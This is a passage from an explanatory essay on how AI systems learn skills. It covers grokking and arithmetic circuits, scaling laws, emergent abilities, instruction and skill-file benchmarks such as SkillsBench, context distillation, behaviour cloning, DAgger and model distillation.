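People also designed much of what the trained networks start with. Zarechnev began with another entrant's 242-parameter network and shrank it with twelve design changes, often after studying what the trained weights had in common. For instance, he placed the ten digits at equal steps along a circle, so three learned numbers replaced a table of 20. He fixed the position markers in advance and used one block of weights for three purposes. Training found the remaining 57 numbers, but within a structure that already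 suited addition. This supports Brooks's point that when learning takes over, human design moves to other parts of the work.

The training data also had to be designed. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to nine, which happens one time in ten. Random sums therefore rarely contain a carry that runs through five more columns, so the network gets little practice at it. Zarechnev made 80% of the early examples heavy in carries and then gradually removed this bias. All three training runs of a 74-parameter version succeeded, compared with only about one in ten for a 75-parameter version trained with the earlier method.

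A network could also reach the 99% pass mark without learning to carry in general. Liu calculated that a network that looks at only three columns at a time, the current one and the two before it, should score 99.5%, although it fails on sums with three carries in a row.

### How a skill forms during training

For roughly the first 20,000 steps of a typical run, Zarechnev's networks got 50 to 70% of individual digits right but almost no complete sums. Then, in the kind of delayed jump researchers call grokking, the share of complete sums they got right rose to over 90% within a few thousand steps.

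Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the term in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, and held back part of each table as a test. In one experiment, a network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do equally well on the test. It apparently memorised the examples first and found a general rule much later.

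Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out one such rule in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their network added numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It represented each number $a$ as an angle on a circle, in the form of $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. It then combined two numbers with a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

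The network added $a$ and $b$ in a way that amounts to turning a dial by one angle and then by another. It scored each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct, and added up the scores for a few values of $w$, which sets how far the dial turns per unit. Researchers call a working part like this a circuit.

The circuit had begun to form well before the test score jumped, but the network still relied on memorised answers while the circuit grew. Weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights during training, favoured the general method because it works with smaller weights than memorisation does. The score jumped as the network dropped its memorised answers, although the change inside the network was more gradual.

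Networks that learn ordinary addition use different methods. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* examined a one-layer network that handles each digit of the answer in a separate, parallel stream. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) traced each step to particular attention heads in a network that writes its answer from left to right. The first digit can depend on a carry from the rightmost column, so the network classifies each column by whether it produces a carry, blocks one or passes one along, and combines the results before it writes anything.

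Later studies found related methods in full language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models store numbers on a helix, a circle stretched along a line, and add them by a form of rotation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one set of pathways estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

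Zarechnev's 2026 analysis shows how much a network's design affects what it learns. After he forced one block of weights to do three jobs, the retrained network learned to carry differently, using the digits it had already output.

### Scaling laws

Larger networks trained on more text have a lower loss, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

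$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, since nobody can predict text perfectly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rechecked the fit and found that the original constants didn't match the data well. They estimated $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $a = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $b = 0.366$.

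Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens. With the new constants, the formula gives

$$L = 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1.97,$$

after rounding. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need about 100 times as much computation. Its predicted loss is 1.89. In other words, Chinchilla is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens, and the much larger model would be choosing among 6.6.

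Even a drop of 0.09 in the average loss could reflect a great many new skills, because learning all of arithmetic lowers it by only 0.00023 in the example above. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the smooth curve is the sum of many separate skills, each of which a network learns fairly abruptly. If so, developers could forecast the loss accurately and still not know which skills the next model would have. The constants come from one family of models and one kind of data, so they don't apply directly to current models.

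### Do skills appear suddenly as models grow?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Extending the curve from the smaller models would not have predicted this. If dangerous skills can appear in the same way, developers may get no warning.

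Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. More than 92% of the apparent cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, involved one of two all-or-nothing measures. An 11-digit answer shows the effect. If a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability, its score for whole answers is that probability to the power of 11:

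| Individual digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% |
| 70% | 2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test counts only fully correct answers, steady improvement on individual digits looks like no progress followed by a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for partly correct answers, arithmetic performance improved smoothly with model size.

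This explains part of what Zarechnev saw. With 70% of digits correct, a network should get about 2% of sums right, close to the near-zero score he reports. But to get 90% of sums right, it needs about 99% of digits correct, so its accuracy on digits must also have risen quickly. The carrying circuit does seem to have formed over a short part of the training run.

Later work has supported each side in part. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models stayed at chance level until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when scored with measures that give partial credit. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same small networks from different random starting points. At intermediate sizes, some copies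 learned the skill and others didn't, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, so a developer who trains only one model of each size could see a sudden jump in performance.

The size at which a skill appears isn't fixed either. Several AdderBoard entrants saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, but better designs later worked with fewer than 100. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used a similar shift in language models. Fine-tuning on a task brought out the skill in weaker models, and the researchers could sometimes use this to predict when the skill would appear without fine-tuning, in models trained with up to about four times as much computation.

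Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right that a jump in a test score is poor evidence of a jump in the underlying skill. But some skills do form abruptly, and a smooth measure helps forecast a skill only if someone has thought to test for it in advance.

### Which documents teach a model to reason?

A model might answer a mathematics question correctly because the answer appeared in its training data, or because it learned the procedure from other examples. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each question in a set, they estimated how much each of five million pretraining documents had made the model's answer more or less likely. Retraining the models without each document would have taken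 too much computation, so they used influence functions, which use gradients to approximate the effect of removing a document.

The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 37% with the larger. For reasoning questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the figures were 7% and 0%. Documents that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others that had different numbers. Many of them showed how to do the calculation in words, formulas or computer code. The models seem to have learned a procedure from many sources instead of looking up individual answers.

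Influence functions are approximate, and five million documents are a small sample of such models' training data, so an answer missing from the sample could have been elsewhere in the corpus. The reasoning questions were also simple, so the result may not extend to long proofs.

Retraining on changed data is a more direct test. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, trained models with and without computer code in the pretraining data. The models trained with code did up to 8.2% better, in relative terms, on reasoning tasks in ordinary language, which fits the finding that code was among the influential documents. Removing data to prevent a skill is therefore harder, because the documents that teach the skill may be about something else.

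## Can a model learn a skill by being told how?

Instructing a model is much quicker than training it on data, because its behaviour changes as soon as it reads the instructions. This works well when the model can already carry out each step and lacks only the procedure. There is less evidence that an explanation alone can give a model a skill when it can't yet do the steps.

People use "instruction" for three practices. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow directions in general, so it changes the weights. Prompting puts directions or examples for a particular task into the context. Skill files store such directions for later use. Prompts and skill files work only on a model that can already follow directions.

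### Training a model to follow directions

A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it is given. Given "Explain how to add two long numbers", it may produce more exam questions, because questions often follow one another in its training text. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote about 60 existing datasets as instructions with correct responses and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them. They held out whole types of task, so a model tested on translation, for example, had not trained on any translation instructions. With no examples in its prompt, the tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The same training worsened performance on new types of task in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Much smaller models now follow instructions well, so that size limit came from the methods of the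 time.

Instruction tuning seems mostly to bring out skills the model already has. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though the smaller model can hardly have contained more knowledge. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues turned a 65-billion-parameter model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which is very little data for teaching new skills.

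### How text in the prompt changes what a model does

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The weights stay fixed, so the examples change the model's behavior through attention, which lets earlier text affect how the network processes later text.

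Suppose a prompt reads "blick 7, zorp 4, blick" and the model has to supply the next token. For each position $i$, the network computes a key $k_i$, which other positions can match against, and a value $v_i$, which carries content. For the current position it computes a query $q$. Attention then returns a weighted average of the values:

$$\sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

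An earlier layer has marked the "7" as coming after "blick" and the "4" as coming after "zorp". The query from the final "blick" matches positions that come after an earlier "blick". If the match $q\cdot k_i$ is 5 for the "7", 1 for the "4" and very low elsewhere, the "7" gets 98% of the attention and the network predicts 7. If someone changes the 7 in the prompt to a 3, the same weights produce a 3. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes this circuit, which forms abruptly during training, around the time models become much better at using their context.

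Examples in a prompt may also just select a task the model already knows. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues gave models pairs of opposites and recorded the output of a few attention heads. When they added that output to a run with no examples, the model still produced opposites. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues assigned random labels to the examples in classification prompts, and accuracy barely fell. The models apparently took the format and possible answers from the examples and already knew how to classify.

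In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei, Wei and colleagues swapped the labels on the examples in a prompt, so that positive reviews were marked negative. Small models mostly ignored the swap, but the largest ones followed it, so they had learned from the examples a rule that contradicted their training.

### Does the explanation itself teach?

An early test, *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2011), used the strategy game Civilization II. Its program chose each move by playing out many simulated games. For every situation, a small neural network selected the most relevant sentence in the game's manual, predicted which words described actions or conditions, and used this information to help score the possible moves. The program learned how to use the sentences from the results of its simulated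 games, without anyone labelling them. It won about 79% of full games against the computer opponent, compared with 46% for a version without the manual.

Only part of this gain came from reading. A version given the manual's words in scrambled order did worse than the one with the real manual but still better than the one with no text. The program also had to play a great deal to make sense of the advice, so it learned through both instruction and invention.

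Language models can use a manual without such practice. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences for Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Translations were scored out of 100 by how closely their letters matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated about as well as that person.

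A grammar book contains both explanations and many example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested them separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* Almost all of the improvement from the book came from the example sentences, and they found no evidence that the models made effective use of the grammatical explanations when translating. A summary of the language's grammatical features did help with tasks about grammar itself, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed.

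Explanation worked better for long addition. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022), Zhou, Nova and colleagues wrote prompts that worked through a few sums and spelled out every step, including how to calculate each carry. The model made about a ninth as many errors as it did with the best earlier prompts, and it could add numbers longer than any in the examples. When the researchers put the same mistake into every worked step, the model's answers went wrong too, which suggests that it was following the written procedure. Explanations probably helped less with translation because using an unfamiliar grammar means applying dozens of new rules at once, whereas addition needs only a few rules and the model could already add single digits.

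These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. A newer test, *CL-bench* (2026) by Dou, Zhang and colleagues, has 1,899 tasks based on 500 texts by human experts. The texts contain material that can't have been in the models' training data, such as invented legal systems and the rules of new games. Ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the texts, GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1%, so nearly all of its success depended on them.

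The scores are low partly because an answer must meet all of a task's criteria, and each task has about 17 on average. A model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would pass about 24% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 may therefore have followed most of the new rules while rarely following all of them. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

### How a model uses a skill file

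Anthropic introduced the now common format for skill files in October 2025. Each skill is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a one-line description, followed by the directions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. In use, a skill file typically works like this:

1. The harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's context.
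2. If a description seems to fit the task, the model opens the file, and the harness adds the full directions to the context.
3. The model follows the directions, and opens the reference documents or runs the scripts only if it needs them.

The context stays short because a model with a hundred installed skills reads only their short descriptions until it opens one of the files. But the model may never open a good file if its description is vague.

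A skill file differs from a tool such as a search engine or a calculator. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool makes an operation possible, while a skill covers when to use it, in what order, what can go wrong and how to check the result. A skill for reviewing research papers might describe which databases to search, how to group the results and how to cite them.

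### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skill files help. It tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks from 11 domains, including healthcare, manufacturing and software engineering. A program checked the result of each task. The models worked under three conditions: without a skill file, with files people had prepared, and with directions the model first wrote for itself. This produced 7,308 usable runs. The prepared files raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, though results got worse on 16 tasks.

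A revised version by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), also titled *SkillsBench*, has newer models, a different set of tasks and a stricter procedure for self-written files. The main result hardly changed:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and domains | 84 tasks in 11 domains | 87 tasks in 8 domains |
| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Pass rate without skill files | 24.3% | 33.9% |
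| Pass rate with prepared files | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Tasks that got worse | 16 | 13 |
| Self-written files compared with none | −1.3 points, on 5 combinations | −8.1 to −11.5 points, on 3 combinations |

In the revised version, every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The files helped most where a task depended on a specialist convention. One task was to estimate flood risk from river data. Without a skill file, models tried various statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The file named the distribution that American government hydrologists use for this and gave the software commands to fit it. With the file, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. These models could already run a statistical calculation, and the file specified which one. Software engineering and mathematics, which pretraining covers well, gained only about 10 to 12 points.

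Some files made results worse because they recommended a more complex method than the task needed, or one that the model couldn't debug when it failed. Others replaced a simple approach that the model would have handled well by itself. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skill files, reports that the largest loss on a task in the first version was 39.3 points. The largest loss in the revised version was 7.4 points.

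The tests also favoured skill files in some ways. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the first version, notes that contributors wrote the files alongside the tasks. One file, for comparing hedge fund holdings, included a script for exactly the two quarters in the question. It didn't contain the answer, but few users have a file that fits their problem so closely. The gain of 51.9 points in healthcare came from only two tasks. The critique therefore suggests that 16.2 points may be the most users should expect.

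### When the model has to find the right file

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested that suspicion with a library of 34,198 public skill files. They ran 84 SkillsBench tasks and made the conditions more realistic step by step. Claude Opus 4.6 performed as follows:

| Skill files available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The prepared files, with orders to load them all | 55.4% |
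| The prepared files, with loading left to the model | 51.2% |
| The prepared files mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| Files the model finds in the library, with the prepared ones included | 40.1% |
| Files the model finds in the library, with the prepared ones removed | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

The advantage over having no files falls from 20 points to 3. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with files from the public library than with none, probably because they put effort into following directions that didn't fit. Part of the problem is that models often don't open the files. Even with only the prepared files available, Claude loaded all of them in just 49% of runs, and adding distracting files cut this to 31%. But Kimi opened at least one prepared file in 86% of runs, and ordering it to load them all made no real difference to its results. The revised *SkillsBench*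 likewise found that failures often came after a model had opened the right file.

Liu and colleagues then had each model try the task, judge which of the files it had found were useful, and rewrite them for that task. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the prepared files were still in the library, but didn't improve it when they were removed (37.9%, against 38.4% before). Rewriting let the model pick out and combine useful directions, but it couldn't supply knowledge that none of the files contained.

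The revised *SkillsBench* counted about two million public skill files, including some duplicates, and rated their average quality at 6.2 out of 12, compared with 10.1 for the files in its own tests. About 60% of the packages its researchers could download contained only a SKILL.md file, with instructions but no code. A later test, *SkillBuffBench* (2026), may come closer to everyday use because its design has models choose from an installed library and may also let them carry over memory from earlier work, but it doesn't yet report results.

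### Can a model write its own skill files?

In the first version of SkillsBench, models that wrote down procedures before starting a task did about as well as models that did not. The procedures were often too general to help, such as advice to use a certain data-processing library with no detail on how to use it.

In the revised version, one session wrote the files and a fresh session tried to solve the task with them. Results fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points, but only part of the drop reflects the quality of the files. Li and colleagues examined 12 selected runs from two of the harnesses and found that the solving session had ignored the files in 10 of them. In the third harness, both sessions shared a single run, and writing the files sometimes took up the whole run before solving could begin.

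When models did use their files, they could repeat the errors in them. One file gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, with no caveat, and included a conversion script. In both solving sessions, the model ran the script without question and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. This example is not clear-cut, though, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well.

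A more general reason to expect little from unaided writing is that the text comes from the same weights that will later process it, so it adds no outside information. In Dietterich's terms, the model has gained no new knowledge, though writing may still help it organise the knowledge it already has. A file based on experience does add information, because attempts reveal how the environment responds and which mistakes the model tends to make. Such a file is an invention stored as text, which later runs use as instruction.

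A study of screenwriting supports this explanation. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, wanted a model to write episodes of short online dramas more like a professional. They compared two ways of getting writing rules from the same 20 series. In one, the model read the professional scripts and summarised what made them good. In the other, it saw only an outline of each episode, wrote its own version, compared this with the professional script and turned the differences into rules.

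Professionals end 62% of episodes in the middle of the action. On six unseen series, the model did this in 34% of episodes without any rules, in 32% with 131 rule cards it had derived from reading good scripts, and in 67% with 23 cards derived from its own failed attempts. Good scripts don't contain beginner's mistakes, so reading them can't show a model which ones it makes. However, the measures cover particular writing habits, and an episode that ends abruptly can still be bad.

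Two other systems learn from experience with the help of reinforcement learning. In *SkillRL*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, study the successes and failures of a 7-billion-parameter model and write short lessons from both. Each lesson had a name, a principle and a note on when to apply it. The small model gained little from the lessons at first, so the researchers fine-tuned it on o3's demonstrations of how to use them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning while o3 added lessons for the kinds of task it still did badly on. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the small model succeeded in 89.9% of tasks, compared with 77.6% for the same base model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This difference can't be attributed to the lessons alone, because the model also learned from the demonstrations.

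*Skill-R1* (Vishe, Surana and colleagues, 2026) left the model that did the tasks unchanged and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite the first model's skill files after seeing which attempts had succeeded. On GAIA, a set of questions that require research with files and web pages, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 6.1% to 41.8%. But the system revises the file for a question after a verifier has marked attempts at that same question. The score therefore shows how well the system can improve with repeated feedback, and isn't good evidence that the finished files would help with new questions.

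Tao, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSkill*, provide a comparison on separate test questions. They used one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with several kinds of skill:

| Source of the skill | Search questions | Mathematics | Questions about documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 22.4 | 86.9 |
| Text that a language model wrote unaided | 65.0 | 28.8 | 88.0 |
| Trace2Skill: text drawn from records of past runs | 68.5 | 27.2 | 88.0 |
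| GEPA: text improved by searching over prompts | 68.6 | 28.8 | 85.1 |
| SkillOpt: text revised after feedback on attempts | 71.2 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| SoftSkill: 32 trained vectors in place of text | 75.7 | 64.5 | 88.2 |
| LoRA: a small set of extra trained weights | 78.6 | 58.9 | 87.7 |

In mathematics, SkillOpt did far better than directions written unaided, while Trace2Skill and GEPA did no better. Access to experience therefore doesn't guarantee better results, and much depends on how a system turns that experience into directions.

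### The limits of context, and moving an instruction into the weights

A model has to process an instruction in its context each time the instruction is used. Longer instructions can also be less effective. In the revised *SkillsBench*, tasks with short or medium-length skill files gained 19 to 21.5 points, while the five tasks with the longest files gained only 0.7. Tasks with four or more files gained about half as much as those with two or three. The tasks also differed in other ways, so length may not be the only cause.

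Other tests support this. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Lost in the Middle* that models of the time used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long context. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68%.

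For instructions that a model needs constantly, developers can move the effect into the weights by context distillation. Askell, Bai and colleagues described the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The model first answers many questions with the instruction in its prompt. Developers then remove the instruction and train the model to answer as it did before. In symbols, they look for weights $\theta$ that minimise

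$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $c$ is the instruction, $x$ is a question and $\theta_0$ is the original model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when the retrained model answers without the instruction exactly as the original did with it.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) applied this to 8-digit addition in *Learning by Distilling Context*. Their model first worked through sums step by step, then learned to give the answers directly. Because the model is trained to imitate its own instructed answers, it is unlikely to do much better than it already could with the instructions. The skill also becomes harder to correct, since changing the weights takes more training and may damage other skills, whereas a person can correct a line in a skill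 file in seconds.

SoftSkill falls between writing a skill as text and training it into a model's weights. A model normally turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Tao and colleagues start with the vectors for the first 32 tokens of a written skill and adjust them by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The trained vectors then replace the whole text. In the table above, they beat every written skill on search questions and mathematics while taking up far less of the context.

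Trained vectors were less reliable on longer tasks. A larger model succeeded on spreadsheet tasks 39.6% of the time without a skill, 52.5% with a written skill and 28.2% with trained vectors. Training also makes the skill unreadable. In an ALFWorld experiment, the words nearest to the trained vectors were still those of the original text, but replacing the vectors with those words removed the improvement.

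## What does a system gain by copying demonstrations?

Imitation can capture skills that people can't put into words, such as the small corrections that keep a car in its lane. The driver only has to drive while a computer records the view ahead and the position of the steering wheel. The designers also don't need to write a formula for good driving, as they would to define the reward in reinforcement learning. The main weakness is that the recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator got into.

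### Behaviour cloning

The simplest kind of imitation is behaviour cloning, which trains a system to predict what the demonstrator would do in each situation. Suppose the data consist of $n$ recorded runs of $T$ steps, and the demonstrator took action $a_{i,t}$ in situation $x_{i,t}$ at step $t$ of run $i$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives every possible action a probability. Training looks for the policy with the lowest value of

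$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(a_{i,t}\mid x_{i,t}).$$

Training a system to copy demonstrations uses the loss from next-token prediction, with actions in place of tokens. The system doesn't act during training, and it gets no score for how well the task went.

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used behaviour cloning in the late 1980s to build ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van. It took a 30 by 32 pixel camera image as input and produced a steering direction. By 1991 it could learn to follow a road from about five minutes of watching a person drive. But a good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the demonstrations never showed how to get back there. To teach ALVINN to recover, Pomerleau added hand-coded software that made 14 copies of each image, shifted and rotated as if the van had drifted, and calculated the steering that would correct the drift.

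### How small mistakes add up

If a network trained to copy driving demonstrations steers slightly wrong, its next image comes from a different place on the road. That image may be unlike any it trained on, which makes a second mistake more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the task's length. A network that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't change which one it gets next.

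Suppose that a copy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is in situations like the demonstrator's. In the worst case it never recovers, and every step after the first mistake is also wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$ steps, and its probability is at most $\varepsilon$. Adding up over all the steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le T^2\varepsilon.$$

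For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the sum is about 5, and the simpler limit $T^2\varepsilon$ is 10. If one mistake never led to another, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\varepsilon = 0.1$. Doubling the length of the task doubles $T\varepsilon$ but quadruples $T^2\varepsilon$. The limit describes the worst case, and in many tasks a mistake leads to fewer further mistakes.

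### Labelling the learner's own situations

ALVINN's altered images worked because Pomerleau could calculate the right steering for each one. For most tasks no such formula exists, but the demonstrator can often supply the answer. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

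1. The demonstrator does the task, and a first policy trains on the recording.
2. The policy does the task itself. For every situation it gets into, the demonstrator gives the action that would have been right.
3. A new policy trains on these labelled situations together with all the earlier data.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for several rounds, and the developers keep the policy that performs best on a separate check.

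After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant. $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches by acting, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. When $u$ is 1, the main term in the example is $T\varepsilon = 0.1$, compared with 10 for plain behaviour cloning.

This improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. A car that drifts towards the kerb can steer back within a few steps, so $u$ is small. But if a robot drops a glass, even a skilled demonstrator can't undo the mistake. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the limit is again $T^2\varepsilon$.

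Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track the kart could fall off. With plain behaviour cloning, extra laps by the human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and after 15 rounds it never fell. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get away from one. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert labelled those situations and later policies learned to escape.

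### When the penalty disappears

DAgger takes a lot of work when the demonstrator is a person, who must comment on every step. Plain behaviour cloning is still more common, and it often works better than the quadratic limit suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) offers an explanation. It analyses the chance that a copy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run, instead of counting errors step by step. With the logarithmic loss given above, this chance shrinks in proportion to the number of recorded runs, and under certain conditions it doesn't depend on their length.

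For example, suppose a copy departs from the demonstrator in one run out of 100. Even if it scores nothing in that run, it loses at most 1% of the achievable score on average, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a point, this maximum loss in points grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

The result assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, that one policy covers all steps, and that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. The quadratic penalty can return if the system needs a separate policy for each step, or if the demonstrator acts partly at random and mistakes are not recoverable. Foster and colleagues trained systems to copy a simulated walking robot and a player of the Atari game BeamRider, and neither copy got worse relative to its demonstrator in longer runs.

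The kart experiment probably broke the third assumption. Its policy was a simple weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image, which is unlikely to match a person's driving exactly however many laps it trains on. A large network comes closer to meeting the assumption. Foster and colleagues still expect labelling the situations the learner itself gets into to help in practice, for reasons their theory doesn't capture.

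Robot developers now use both approaches. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that controls two-armed wheeled robots. It trained on about 400 hours of household tasks that people had demonstrated by remote control in roughly 100 homes, as well as on data from other kinds of robot and from the web. The robots could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the data, almost as well as a version that had trained in the test homes.

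For a successor, π*0.6, the company had people take over when a robot made a mistake and show it how to recover, much as in DAgger. The company combined these corrections with reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the robots got more than twice as much done per hour and failed about half as often. Because the company introduced both at once, the result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

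### Distillation

The demonstrator can also be another AI model. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. The student can copy the teacher's text, which is behaviour cloning with tokens as actions. If developers have access to the teacher's internals, the student can instead learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text. For example, if the teacher gave "2" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4, the probabilities show that the choice was close, but the single token "2" does not.

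Distillation became popular in early 2023, when several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on nearly 90,000 conversations and answers that people had posted online. Raters who didn't know which model was which judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

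Tests with known answers gave a different picture. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, training on the conversations lowered the scores:

| Training data from ChatGPT | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Conversations on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

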